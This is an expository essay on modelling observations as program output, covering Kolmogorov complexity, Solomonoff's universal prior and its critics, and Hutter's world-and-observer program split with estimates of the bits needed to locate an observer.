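# Modelling observations as the output of a program: subjective experience and the external world

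## Writing experience as a string and a hypothesis as a program

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have used it to model an observer who must work out what the world is like from sensory input. In these models, the observer's evidence is a string of symbols, and a hypothesis about the world is a program that prints the string. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff set out the basic idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). He treated induction, the inference from past cases to new ones, as continuing a very long sequence of symbols containing all the information used in the inference. He thought almost any problem of induction could be put in this form.

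### The camera and the observation string

A robot's video camera has a sensor that turns light into an electrical signal. A converter turns the signal into zeros and ones, and a computer adds these to the end of a file and never erases any. After an hour, the file contains everything the camera received in that hour, in order, but no record of what happened outside its view. The content of this file is the camera's observation string.

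The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses this example to introduce the assumption that any observer's experience of the world consists of one binary sequence that lengthens with time. This is plainly true of a robot with a camera. For a human, the signals in the optic nerve and other sensory nerves could take the place of the camera's data. People forget some of what they observe, so Hutter suggests that one could record a person's nerve signals from birth and make them available on request, or that the theory could allow for uncertain and half-remembered observations.

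The results of experiments and the testimony of other people enter the string as bits, just as the colour of a wall does. A physicist observes an electron only indirectly, by seeing a pointer move on a dial or a track on a screen, and a camera in the laboratory would record the same thing. A book reaches its reader as patterns of light, and a lesson reaches a pupil as light and sound. Hutter counts all of these among the observer's past observations. This lets him avoid much of the argument about how a theory's terms correspond to things, because people need only agree on whether two finite strings are identical.

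Hutter calls the resulting theory of knowledge "spartan", and the word fits because the theory starts only from the bits. Classical accounts, such as the one on which knowledge is justified true belief, start from believers, propositions and truth, all of which are open to dispute. Hutter treats everything beyond the bits that an observer takes to exist, from tables to other people, as a construction out of the string, and he is willing to call it "pure 'imagination'". This is a strong claim, and it goes beyond what the camera example supports. The example shows that a file can store what a sensor receives, but it doesn't show whether a file could also hold what it feels like to see red.

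### Turing machines and programs

Treating a hypothesis as a program requires an exact definition of "program". The usual definition is based on the Turing machine, a simple imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 to prove that no mechanical procedure can settle every question of a certain kind in logic. The machine has a tape, which is a row of squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its rules determine, for each pair of state and scanned symbol, which symbol the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next.

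The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that writes an infinite string using only two rules. The machine starts on a blank tape in its first state. In that state it writes 0, moves one square to the right and switches to its second state. In the second state it writes 1, moves right and switches back, so it keeps writing 010101… without end.

A Turing machine is an idealisation with unlimited tape and unlimited time, so it can compute some things that would require more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. But a program can serve as a hypothesis even if nobody could ever run it, just as an equation can describe an orbit that nobody has calculated.

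Turing next wrote the rules of a machine as a line of symbols and put that line on the tape of another machine. He then designed a single machine, now called a universal Turing machine, that can read any such line and imitate the machine it describes. One region of its tape holds the rules, and another holds a running record of the imitated machine's tape contents, head position and current state. The universal machine finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry, and repeats. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, according to which every step-by-step computation can be done by some Turing machine. If the thesis is right, a universal Turing machine can do all of these computations, given the right line of symbols.

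That line of symbols is the program. It is itself a string, so it has a definite length in bits, as does any hypothesis written in this form. In principle, we can therefore measure a theory's simplicity by counting bits, instead of judging it by taste as we ordinarily do.

### Description length

The description length of a string, also called its Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print that string.

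A program that prints a string of a million zeros needs the number of repetitions and an instruction to print 0 that many times. The number one million takes 20 binary digits. A string of a billion zeros is a thousand times as long, but its count takes only 30 digits and the rest of the program stays the same. The description length of such a string is therefore much smaller than the length of the string.

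If we toss a fair coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the best available program for the record will almost certainly be a print command followed by the million bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. The coin could land tails a million times in a row, and the record would then have a very short description, because *K* depends only on the string and not on how it was produced.

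The value of *K* depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translating program, so changing machines alters description lengths by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. This difference hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can outweigh everything else for a string of ten. The same reasoning applies to the choice of code for an observer's data. Nerve fibres fire in parallel, so someone has to choose an order for merging their signals into a single sequence. As long as a short program can convert one ordering into another and back, the choice makes little difference to the description length of a long record.

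A more serious limitation is that no program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose *K* exceeds some enormous threshold. The second program would itself be a description of that string, and with a large enough threshold it would be much shorter than the string's supposed shortest description, which is a contradiction. Any method of compressing a file gives an upper bound on *K*, but there is generally no way to rule out a shorter program.

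### Theories as programs

In *The Limits of Reason* (2006), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin traces the link between theories and short descriptions back to Leibniz, who argued in 1686 that a theory has to be simpler than the data it explains. In modern terms, a useful theory compresses its data into fewer bits. A theory that takes as many bits as its data is worthless, because even random data have a theory of that size, namely the data themselves.

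Newton's mechanics shows how this works for a deterministic theory. Given the positions and velocities of the planets on one night, the laws of motion and gravitation fix their positions on every later night. An astronomer's table of those positions would get longer every year, but a program containing the laws and the starting values could print the same table while staying about the same length. This is why Hutter says that a deterministic theory with its initial conditions is "just" a compact representation of an infinite observation string. The program also makes predictions, because its output continues past the positions the astronomer has already recorded.

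A program needs only finitely many digits of a physical constant, even one whose decimals never end, because measurements have finite accuracy. Hutter cites a standard result that, for smooth models, a constant needs about half of log₂ *n* bits for *n* observations, plus a fixed amount. For a million observations, that is roughly ten bits plus the fixed amount.

A stochastic theory assigns a probability to each possible string rather than determining a single one. The theory that a coin is fair assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to every sequence of *n* tosses. The theory that the coin lands heads with probability 3/4 assigns higher probabilities to sequences with more heads.

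Such a theory can still shorten the record of what happened. If a theory gives a string the probability *P*, there is a code that writes the string in about −log₂ *P* bits, with short codes for likely strings and long codes for unlikely ones. Take a million tosses of the biased coin, with heads in exactly three quarters of them. The fair-coin theory needs a million bits to record these tosses. The biased-coin theory needs about 811,000. The full description of the data then has two parts, a program that computes the distribution and the bits that single out the actual string:

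length of the program + (−log₂ *P*).

A deterministic theory is the special case in which *P* is 1 for the observed string and the second part vanishes.

Hutter applies this sum to the string 11001001000011111101101010100, which could be a record of 29 coin tosses but is also the start of π in binary. The fair-coin theory has a very short program but needs 29 further bits to specify the string. A program for π is longer but needs no further bits. If it is 1,000 bits longer, the coin theory gives the shorter total until the string reaches 1,000 digits. After that, the π theory gives the shorter total, by a margin that grows with each new digit. This seems right, because 29 digits are only weak evidence for something as specific as π, while 10,000 would be overwhelming evidence.

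Most actual theories cover only a fraction of what an observer sees. A model of the planets, for example, does not predict the traffic outside the observatory. Hutter therefore adds a table of the bits that the theory misses or gets wrong, and counts the table's length along with the program's. A more accurate theory needs a shorter table, so it may be shorter in total even if its program is longer.

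Several programs can output the same past observations and then diverge, so we still need a way to decide which to trust. Solomonoff addressed this problem with the universal prior, which gives short programs most of the weight.

### Where is the world?

If a second camera in the room faces the first, the two files will differ almost from the first bit, and neither will contain a marker showing that both cameras were in the same place. Each string belongs to one observer, whereas the room, on the ordinary view, would exist even if both cameras were switched off.

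The definition of description length mentions a string, a machine and a program, but no room. A program that prints the first camera's file might simulate walls, lamps and a robot, and then calculate what light falls on the lens. It might instead compress the data without containing anything that resembles a room. Both programs count as hypotheses, and the definition distinguishes them only by length. Hutter lists the existence of an objective world, independent of any particular observer in it, as a separate premise alongside the claim that experience is a single binary sequence. If the data are private to one observer and the hypotheses are whatever programs reproduce those data, it is unclear where the formalism represents the world that is supposed to exist for everyone.

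Kelvin McQueen and Markus Müller's *Realism about the external world* (2026) defines external-world realism as the view that there is an external physical world, governed by laws of physics, that everyone inhabits. Materialists accept it, and so do dualists, who think minds exist in addition to matter. It is weaker than scientific realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes as belief in the content of the best scientific theories, including their claims about things too small to see. An external-world realist can therefore believe in tables and chairs but have doubts about protons.

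Traditional idealism holds that everything that exists is in some way mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idealism* (2015) uses as its model case George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that only minds and their ideas exist. An idealist can believe in many minds, unlike a solipsist, who believes that only one exists. McQueen and Müller, who disagree with each other about realism, use the word "idealism" more broadly, for a view in which observers' states are fundamental and any shared physical world derives from them. In Müller's version, these states are abstract patterns and need not be conscious.

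According to the article *Instrumentalism*, an instrumentalist regards a scientific theory as a tool for making predictions and achieving other practical ends, not as a literal description of nature. In the camera example, an instrumentalist would judge a program that simulates a room to be good if it predicts the next bits correctly, but would not treat that success as a reason to think the simulated walls correspond to anything. An instrumentalist may still believe in the room on other grounds.

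## Predicting the next observation from all programs at once

Solomonoff's method keeps every program that has matched the observation string, even where the programs disagree about the next bit. It weights each program's prediction by the program's length, halving the weight for every extra bit. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff offered four such models of induction, but he had few rigorous results about them and was not certain that all four agreed. The mathematician Leonid Levin formulated the idea precisely around 1970, as the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

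### Random bits in, observations out

Levin's version uses a universal Turing machine with three tapes. The machine reads its input tape once, from left to right, and writes on its output tape in the same direction, never erasing anything. It uses a third tape, on which it can move both ways, for scratch work. Mathematicians call such a machine monotone because its output can only grow. A camera's file also only grows, so the output tape can stand for an observation string.

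Suppose we fill the input tape by tossing a fair coin for every square. Most tapes are gibberish, but some begin with a working program. The universal prior of a string *x*, written *M*(*x*), is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*.

To calculate it, we add up programs. The chance that the tape begins with one particular program of ten bits is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If that program makes the machine print *x*, then so does every longer program that starts with the same ten bits, and including those would count the same coin tosses twice. The sum therefore covers only minimal programs, which stop yielding *x* if we remove their last bit:

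*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all minimal programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The output only has to begin with *x*. What the programs print afterwards is the basis for prediction. If *b* is either 0 or 1, then

probability that the next bit is *b* = *M*(*xb*) / *M*(*x*).

This is an ordinary conditional probability. The denominator is the total weight of the programs that have printed the record correctly, and the numerator is the total weight of those that also print *b* next. A single wrong bit permanently removes a program, and the remaining programs keep their original weights.

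Short programs count for far more than long ones. If the shortest program for a record has 100 bits, a 120-bit program for the same record has about a millionth of its weight. Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), an imagined conversation about the method, gives one argument for favouring short programs. Total probability is finite, but complications can be added to a hypothesis without end, so sufficiently complicated hypotheses must each get very little. One of the speakers correctly objects that this would hold for any way of counting complications. The argument even allows weights that rise over the first million lengths and fall only after that. It therefore supports some preference for simplicity in the long run, but not a factor of one half per bit.

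### Three hypotheses and four observations

Suppose only three hypotheses exist. "Always 1" has a 4-bit program, "alternate 1 and 0" has a 6-bit program, and "fair coin" has a 5-bit program, so their weights are 1/16, 1/64 and 1/32. The weights do not add up to 1, but only their proportions matter.

When the first bit is 1, the two deterministic hypotheses keep their full weight because both assigned that bit probability 1. The fair coin assigned it probability 1/2, so its weight halves. The second 1 eliminates the alternating program and halves the coin's weight again. After 1111, "always 1" still has weight 1/16, or 32/512, while "fair coin" has 1/32 × 1/16, or 1/512. The table gives each hypothesis's share of the surviving weight.

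| | Before any data | After 1 | After 11 | After 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always 1" (4 bits) | 4/7 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 32/33 |
| "Alternate 1 and 0" (6 bits) | 1/7 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| "Fair coin" (5 bits) | 2/7 | 1/6 | 1/9 | 1/33 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 6/7 | 3/4 | 17/18 | 65/66 |

The last entry, 65/66, is the sum of 32/33 from "always 1" and half of 1/33 from the coin. The ratio formula gives the same answer. The total weight is 33/512 after four 1s and 65/1,024 after five, and the second divided by the first is 65/66.

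The probability that the next bit is a 1 falls from 6/7 to 3/4 after the first observation, because the alternating program now predicts a 0. If the fifth bit is a 0, "always 1" is ruled out and only the coin remains, so the probability of a 1 becomes 1/2. In the full method, many other programs would also remain at that point, such as one that prints four 1s and then only 0s.

### Programs that stop printing

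*M*(*x*0) and *M*(*x*1) add up to less than *M*(*x*), even though the next bit must be 0 or 1, because some programs print *x* and then run for ever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards *M*(*x*) but not towards either continuation. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure rather than a probability measure.

We can see the effect by adding to the toy example a 5-bit program that prints 1111 and then nothing more. Its weight is 16/512, which raises the total weight after 1111 to 49/512. The next bit is now 1 with probability 65/98 and 0 with probability 1/98, and the remaining 32/98 is assigned to neither.

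It would be natural to remove the silent programs before starting. But no general procedure can identify them, for the same reason that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. What we can do is rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), does this one bit at a time, starting from *M*′ = 1 for the empty string:

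*M*′(*xb*) = *M*′(*x*) × *M*(*xb*) / (*M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1)).

In the example, this turns 65/98 and 1/98 back into 65/66 and 1/66. Solomonoff chose this normalisation over others because it makes *M*′ as large as possible relative to *M*, which improves the guarantee on prediction errors. One could also leave the gap in place. Cole Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two interpretations of the gap, as a chance that the sequence ends and as a defect in the predictor. For an observer, the end of the sequence might mean death, which raises questions about the observer's body that we can't answer from the string alone.

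### Where the randomness comes from

Each program in the sum is deterministic, but one can still represent the fair coin from the toy hypotheses by copying the rest of the input tape onto the output tape. Since the rest of the tape is random, so is the output. To produce a particular string *x* of *n* bits, the tape must contain the five-bit copy instruction followed by *x*, which has probability 2⁻⁵ × 2⁻ⁿ. This is the weight of a 5-bit hypothesis multiplied by the probability that a fair coin gives to *x*. The instruction and *x* together form the two-part description of a stochastic theory from the previous section, with the bits that single out the actual string now on the input tape.

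A program can also imitate a biased coin, with slightly more work. The forum discussion *Solomonoff induction on a random string* considers a source that gives 1 with probability 5/6. A program can imitate it by reading three random bits as a number from 0 to 7. It prints 1 for 0 to 4, prints 0 for 5, and reads three new bits for 6 or 7.

In general, a probabilistic hypothesis is a deterministic program that keeps reading random input. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) compares *M* with a mixture that averages probability distributions directly, weighting each distribution ν by 2^(−*K*(ν)). The mixture includes everything in Levin's class, which contains every computable probability distribution as well as some semimeasures that a computer can only approximate from below. The two agree up to a constant factor that is the same for every string. So it makes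 little difference whether we think of the observer as unsure which deterministic program is running or which probabilistic law holds.

### The convergence theorem

Suppose a program of *k* bits prints the whole observation string, however long it becomes. That program always matches the observations, so *M*(*x*) never falls below 2⁻ᵏ. Each time the method gives a probability of less than one half to the bit that actually comes next, *M*(*x*) falls by more than half. Since *M*(*x*) starts at no more than 1, this can happen at most *k* times. If an observer's sensory stream has a 1,000-bit program, the observer would therefore make at most 1,000 such errors, no matter how long they live.

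When chance is involved, nobody can predict every bit, so we should compare the method with someone who knows the true probabilities. Let μ be the computable distribution that generates the string, and let *K*(μ) be its description length. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared difference between the two predictors' probabilities for a 1, added up over all positions in the string, has an expected total below a fixed limit:

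expected total squared error < ½ *K*(μ) ln 2, approximately.

If *K*(μ) is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. An error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to the total, so we should expect errors of at least that size at no more than about 35,000 positions, even if the string is many billions of bits long. The limit is higher for a more complex source, which is reasonable, since there is more to learn.

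The proof works because the mixture includes the true source, μ. Its weight is about 2^(−*K*(μ)), so the method gives every string at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Sterkenburg calls this property dominance. It means that the method needs at most about *K*(μ) more bits to encode a string than someone who knew μ from the beginning would need.

If a computable source generates the string, the method's probabilities for the next bit approach the source's own, with a limited total error. Because the limit applies only to the total, it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular bit. Hutter illustrates this with an unbroken run of 1s. The probability of a sudden 0 shrinks overall, but it jumps at positions that have short descriptions. A predictor that had seen the sun rise every day would give a higher probability to doom on day 2²⁰ than on a comparable day whose number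 has no short description. Hutter finds this odd but "not completely absurd", and mentions the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000.

The theorem also does not guarantee anything about what the source is. If two programs print the same string for ever, no observation can rule out only one of them, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The predictions will be equally good whichever program is true. Hutter says explicitly that he is concerned with predicting the next symbol, not identifying the true model. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether the surviving program with the most weight describes a world outside the observer.

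Requiring the source to be computable is also a real assumption. The usual Church–Turing thesis does not rule out non-computable physical systems, because it concerns only step-by-step procedures. Hutter thinks the assumption is mild because such a system would overturn the thesis, but that is true only of a stronger, physical version, which Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate. Hutter's better argument is that *M* loses at most a constant amount to any computable mixture of hypotheses, even on strings from a non-computable source. So if nature is not computable, *M* may fail, but no computable mixture will do substantially better.

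Dominance requires only that every computable source have some positive weight, so the predictions would still converge if we replaced 2^(−*K*(μ)) with other positive weights, though with a different limit on the errors. Yet advocates often describe the method as a vindication of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. Hutter defends the weights that favour short programs on the grounds that no other weighting with a short program of its own gives a limit that is better by more than a constant. Sterkenburg adds that we can get the same class of universal priors by filling the input tape from many other computable distributions instead of a fair coin, and that the simple relation between weight and program length then disappears. He concludes that dominance explains the method's success and that it isn't clear what simplicity contributes.

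The choice of weights does at least affect the size of the limit, which matters to an observer with only so much data.

### Which universal machine?

The computer scientist Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with partially resolving the old problem of finding a valid prior, the probabilities one starts from before seeing any data. A universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue for the method more wholeheartedly, citing its theoretical results and philosophical foundations. But each universal machine has its own universal distribution, and these distributions can differ greatly.

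A different machine might have a 2-bit program for "four 1s, then only 0s", while the programs for the three toy hypotheses keep their old lengths. The new hypothesis has weight 1/4, or 128/512, and is consistent with the observation 1111. Changing the machine therefore raises the probability that the next bit is 0 from 1/66 to about 80%, even though the evidence and the rule are the same.

Defenders usually reply that the difference disappears as data accumulate. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so the prior based on one is never smaller than a fixed fraction of the prior based on the other. Both priors therefore satisfy the convergence theorem, and their predictions will almost certainly converge on data from any computable source. In the example, a fifth 1 eliminates the troublesome hypothesis.

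This is true, but we could just as easily have built a machine that favours a switch to 0s after the millionth bit. The fixed fraction depends on the length of the translator, which the theorem doesn't limit. An observer has only a finite string, so a constant that is harmless in the limit may exceed the number of bits they observe in a lifetime. Hutter says he has constants "of reasonable size" in mind, and suggests that 100 would qualify and perhaps even 2³⁰, about a billion. An error limit of a billion bits would be of little use to someone trying to predict tomorrow. Sterkenburg also points out that, for any one string, the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign can be as large as we like if we are free to choose the machines.

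Hutter concedes that predictions for short strings can be arbitrary. He proposes to avoid short strings by placing all our scientific knowledge before the new data and predicting the continuation of the whole. This helps with reasonable machines, but we still have to decide which machines are reasonable. We can't judge that by a machine's simplicity without choosing another machine on which to measure it. Hutter mentions an "interesting attempt" by Müller in 2006 to make *M* unique, but still lists the dependence on the machine among the method's problems.

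Solomonoff instead thought researchers should deliberately put prior information into the machine, by giving short codes to concepts that seem likely to be useful. If they choose well, the true source gets a shorter description and the errors decrease. This is sensible advice, but the prior can no longer be called objective, because researchers with different beliefs will start from different machines.

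### No computer can run it

A computer can approximate *M*(*x*) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds a program's weight to the total whenever the program's output reaches *x*. The total never decreases, and it approaches the true value. But we can never tell how close it is, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print *x* and add a large weight.

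Prediction is harder still, because it requires the ratio of *M*(*xb*) to *M*(*x*). The estimates of both rise as the computer works, so the estimated ratio can move up and down. It converges to the right value, but, as Sterkenburg notes, a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

No cleverer method can avoid the problem, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a second program that runs the predictor at each step and prints the bit to which it gives the lower probability, or a 0 if there is a tie. The second program's output is a computable string, yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it never does better than coin-tossing. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable pattern, and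 *M* can do so only because it is not computable.

Solomonoff wrote in the abstract of a 2009 paper, included in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical prediction. He had earlier proposed the universal prior as a "gold standard" for systems that could only approximate it. Hutter makes a similar case and adds that approximations, including ordinary file compressors, have worked well on many problems. Yudkowsky argues in his dialogue that a solution makes us less confused about a problem even if it would need unlimited computing power. He gives the example of chess, where Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every line of play, long before anyone could build a strong chess computer.

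A commenter on the dialogue, gjm, replies that the comparison is too favourable to Solomonoff. Shannon's search is finite and even a shallow version plays passably, whereas Solomonoff's sum is infinite and restricting it to programs of manageable size and running time gives no limit on the error. gjm still accepts the method as a promising guide, which seems about right. If we have two explanations of the same data and can tell which would make the shorter program, the theory gives us some reason to prefer that one.

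Sterkenburg's more fundamental criticism is that, for any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and a cut-off so that the predictor counts as an approximation to *M*. The advice to approximate *M* therefore excludes no computable predictor until someone specifies the machine and cut-off. The reasons for choosing one over another look very much like the ordinary assumptions about the data that the universal prior was supposed to replace.

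Some variants, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002, make the sum computable by penalising slow programs as well as long ones. In a simple version, a program that needs *t* steps to print *x* has its weight divided by *t*. After a million steps, all the programs that have not yet printed *x* can add at most a millionth between them, so the computation can stop with a known margin of error. However, these variants assume that the world's program is fast. And since such a predictor is computable, Putnam's construction produces a computable string that it fails to predict.

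### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can give both of the usual answers to these two objections, though each may look adequate alone. Defenders answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that different universal priors converge, and the charge of uncomputability by saying that we can use computable approximations. But the approximations need not converge. Sterkenburg endorses the observation behind Neth's argument.

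Putnam's construction shows why the predictions of two computable approximations, *A* and *B*, perhaps based on different machines, can fail to converge even when both receive the same evidence forever. Let *D* be the string that the construction yields for *A*. *A* never assigns the next bit of *D* a probability above one half. But *D* is computable, and *B* may well include a program for it. If so, *B* will eventually assign each next bit a probability close to one.

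A defender might restore convergence by requiring all acceptable approximations to treat the same strings as possible, but they would then all have to exclude the same computable strings in advance, and a universal prior was meant to exclude none. A more attractive defence is that one's real probabilities are those of *M*, and the approximation is only a calculating aid, like a rounded value of π. However, we cannot state how far the approximation is from *M*, as we can for a rounded value of π. It is also unclear what would make it true that a physical reasoner, whose every judgement comes from a computable process, had *M*'s probabilities rather than the approximation's.

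The dilemma therefore succeeds against anyone who wants one prior to be both free of arbitrary choices and usable in practice. It is a weaker objection to using *M* only to define what an ideal observer would expect, since a definition does not have to be computable, although this use still requires choosing a machine. And it should not trouble Bayesians who regard a prior as a statement of one's own starting assumptions, because on their view, as Sterkenburg describes it, there was never going to be a universal prior.

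## Splitting the program into a world and an observer

The universal prior treats whatever produces an observation string as one program, which Hutter splits into two. A world program *q* prints a string *u* that encodes a whole universe, including the parts nobody sees. An observer program *s* then reads *u* and prints the observation string *o*. Physicists seeking a theory of everything are looking for *q*, but Hutter argues that even a perfect *q* may not predict anyone's observations without an *s*.

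### Two programs and a rule for choosing them

We can think of *u* as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film that runs from the beginning of the universe to its end. To print it, *q* needs the universe's initial conditions and the laws that lead from each state to the next. The observer program plays the part of a camera inside the film. It specifies where the camera is, which way it points and what it can register, and it extracts from the file the few bits that reach the sensor. With *U* for the universal machine,

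*U*(*q*) = *u* and *U*(*s*, *u*) = *o*.

Neither program has to wait for the other to finish, which matters if the universe is infinite. When *s* needs a bit of *u* that *q* has not yet written, *q* runs until it writes that bit. If *q* never writes it, *o* has a gap at that point.

Hutter considers only pairs whose output agrees with every bit the observer has received so far. Among these he selects the pair with the smallest total

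Length(*q*) + Length(*s*).

The forecast is whatever the two programs print beyond the end of the record. If the theory involves chance, as quantum mechanics does, the world program assigns a probability to each possible universe, and the observer program gives the probability of each observation string within a given universe. Together they determine *P*(*o*), and −log₂ *P*(*o*) is added to the total, as usual for a stochastic theory.

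The two lengths are added because their sum determines how probable the pair of programs is. If coin tosses supply the bits of both programs, as they did for the universal prior, the chance of getting both is 2^(−Length(*q*) − Length(*s*)), so the pair with the smallest total length is the most probable.

In his own argument, Hutter assumes that we live at a random place in a randomly chosen computable universe. He treats every program up to some huge length as equally likely. A short program can be padded with bits that the machine never reads, so it has more long versions than a program that starts out longer, about a thousand times as many for every ten bits shorter it is. To keep the proof simple, he restricts it to observers who see their whole universe, which makes *s* unnecessary. The proof therefore supports a preference for short world programs, but it doesn't show that a short program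 can probably locate a random place in the universe.

### Universes that contain everything

Hutter charges for *s* because some very cheap theories would otherwise win. Write the counting numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and join them into one string:

1101110010111011110001001…

A program of a few lines can generate this string. It contains every finite string, because a string that begins with 1 is a number in the list, and a string that begins with 0 is the end of one. If a finite string can encode our universe, this string contains that encoding, along with every observation string that anyone will ever record. Hutter calls this the "All-a-Carte" model, and it is a perfect theory of everything by the ordinary standard.

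The string is also useless for prediction. Every pattern of *n* bits appears with the same long-run frequency, 2⁻ⁿ, so any record an observer has is followed by a 0 as often as by a 1. Someone who has seen the sun rise every morning would still give even odds on each bit of what they will observe tomorrow. They could do better only by knowing which occurrence of the record is theirs. An observer who knew they were at the middle bit of 001011011 could predict 0010 to the left and 1011 to the right, but only because they already had all nine bits. A universe encoded as the number *u* is the *u*th entry in the list, so specifying its position means writing out its full encoding.

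An endless sequence of fair coin tosses has the same defect. With probability 1, it contains every finite pattern infinitely often, including our whole history if that is finite. The counting string also contains every finite pattern, so the problem remains even if true randomness doesn't exist.

Few people would defend either of these as physics, but some do defend a third universe of this kind. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all computable universes on one machine. The machine can't run them one after another, because many never end. Instead, it runs one instruction of the first program in an alphabetical list every second step, one instruction of the second program every second remaining step, and so on. The tenth program gets only one step in 1,024, but every moment of every computable universe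 is eventually computed. The inhabitants don't notice the delays, since they and their clocks are part of the computation.

Schmidhuber argues that running all the universes takes less information than running just one, because the program that runs them all is very short, while almost all individual histories, like almost all strings, are incompressible. He applies this to quantum mechanics. If the outcomes of quantum events are truly random, a program for our world alone must list them all. A program that runs all the universes doesn't need this list, because it computes a universe for each possible set of outcomes.

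The saving disappears once we ask what an observer will see. An observer in one of these universes meets one particular set of outcomes, and an observer program can print them only if it first singles out that universe. Hutter shows what this costs. Take any ordinary theory *q* with its observer program *s*. In the ensemble, the new observer program consists of a fixed routine *r* for finding a universe in the output, followed by *q*, to say which universe, followed by *s*. The total is

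Length(*q*) + Length(*s*) + a constant.

So the ensemble is always nearly as good as the best ordinary theory, and never better by more than a constant, because locating the observer in it requires that theory. Without that theory, the ensemble is, in Hutter's words, "a theory of nothing". *Observer localization in multiverse theories* (Hutter, 2011) calls adding the observer's location "necessary and sufficient" to avoid this result, and *The subjective computable universe*, also by Hutter, applies the same remedy to the ensemble of all computable universes. The three examples support the claim that the observer's location is necessary, but whether it is sufficient depends on what an observer program may contain.

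Hutter ranks the counting string last because its observer program has to include the "gargantuan" string *u*. That is right if the program must spell out the address digit by digit. But his formal rule allows *s* to be any program, and a program could compute the address by running the laws of physics. The two programs for the counting string would then together be only a constant longer than those for ordinary physics, as they are for the ensemble. Under the formal rule, the counting string's defect is that the observer program contains all the science, which leaves the world program trivial.

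### What a location costs

Ordinary cosmology puts us at an unremarkable place in an enormous universe, but Hutter estimates that specifying an observer's location there takes only about 111 bits, or 14 bytes. He takes 10¹¹ galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each and multiplies by three to allow for stars that have already died. Once the world program has produced the stars, the observer program can sort them by date of formation and give the Sun's number in the list. A number up to 3 × 10²² takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33.

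For comparison, he estimates the length of known physics, the standard model of particle physics plus gravity. The equations and their twenty or so measured constants would fill about a page, the definitions of the symbols another, and the underlying mathematics a third. A program that uses these to simulate the universe, however slowly, might take ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. This is 160,000 bits, more than a thousand times the length of the address. He suspects that the shortest program is much shorter, perhaps a tenth of that, but the address would still add less than one per cent to its length.

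These are guesses, as he admits, and the 111 bits leave out the routines *s* needs to recognise a star and a person in the raw output of *q*. Giving coordinates instead avoids both routines. Picking out one cubic metre and one second in a region 10²⁷ metres across and 14 billion years old takes about 330 bits, which is still very little. However, neither figure covers the observer's senses. A program that prints a person's nerve signals must specify which physical events count as signals and in what order to read them. Hutter sets this part aside when he does the sum, so his result shows only that an observer's location takes few bits to specify.

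We can compare older pictures of the world by how much information they need to locate the observer. A young child puts itself at the centre of everything, at coordinates (0, 0, 0), and needs no information to specify its location. The geocentric picture makes the child one person among billions, the heliocentric picture makes the Earth one planet among eight, and modern cosmology makes the Sun one star among 3 × 10²². Each step leaves a new unanswered question, such as why I am this person or why we live on this planet. In the program model, the answer is a number that the observer program has to include.

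In return, we get a better *q*. Hutter illustrates this with the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric world program describes the sky more or less as we see it, so its observer program is simple. The heliocentric world program is simpler than the geocentric one, but its observer program must convert orbits around the Sun into positions seen from a moving Earth. If both fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric pair would be better only if it saved more in *q* than the conversion added to *s*. In fact, the geocentric model also makes more errors, and the bits needed to correct them count against it.

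An extra 111 bits reduces a theory's weight by a factor of about 2.6 × 10³³. A theory makes up for this by correctly predicting 111 bits that its rival would have to list, and a camera records more than that in a fraction of a second. Specifying a location takes only one more bit each time the number of places doubles, so a universe with 10¹⁰⁰ times as many places would add only about 332 bits. The location adds substantially to a theory's length only when the number of places grows exponentially with the length of the record, as it does in the counting string, where finding a typical record of a million bits takes about a million bits.

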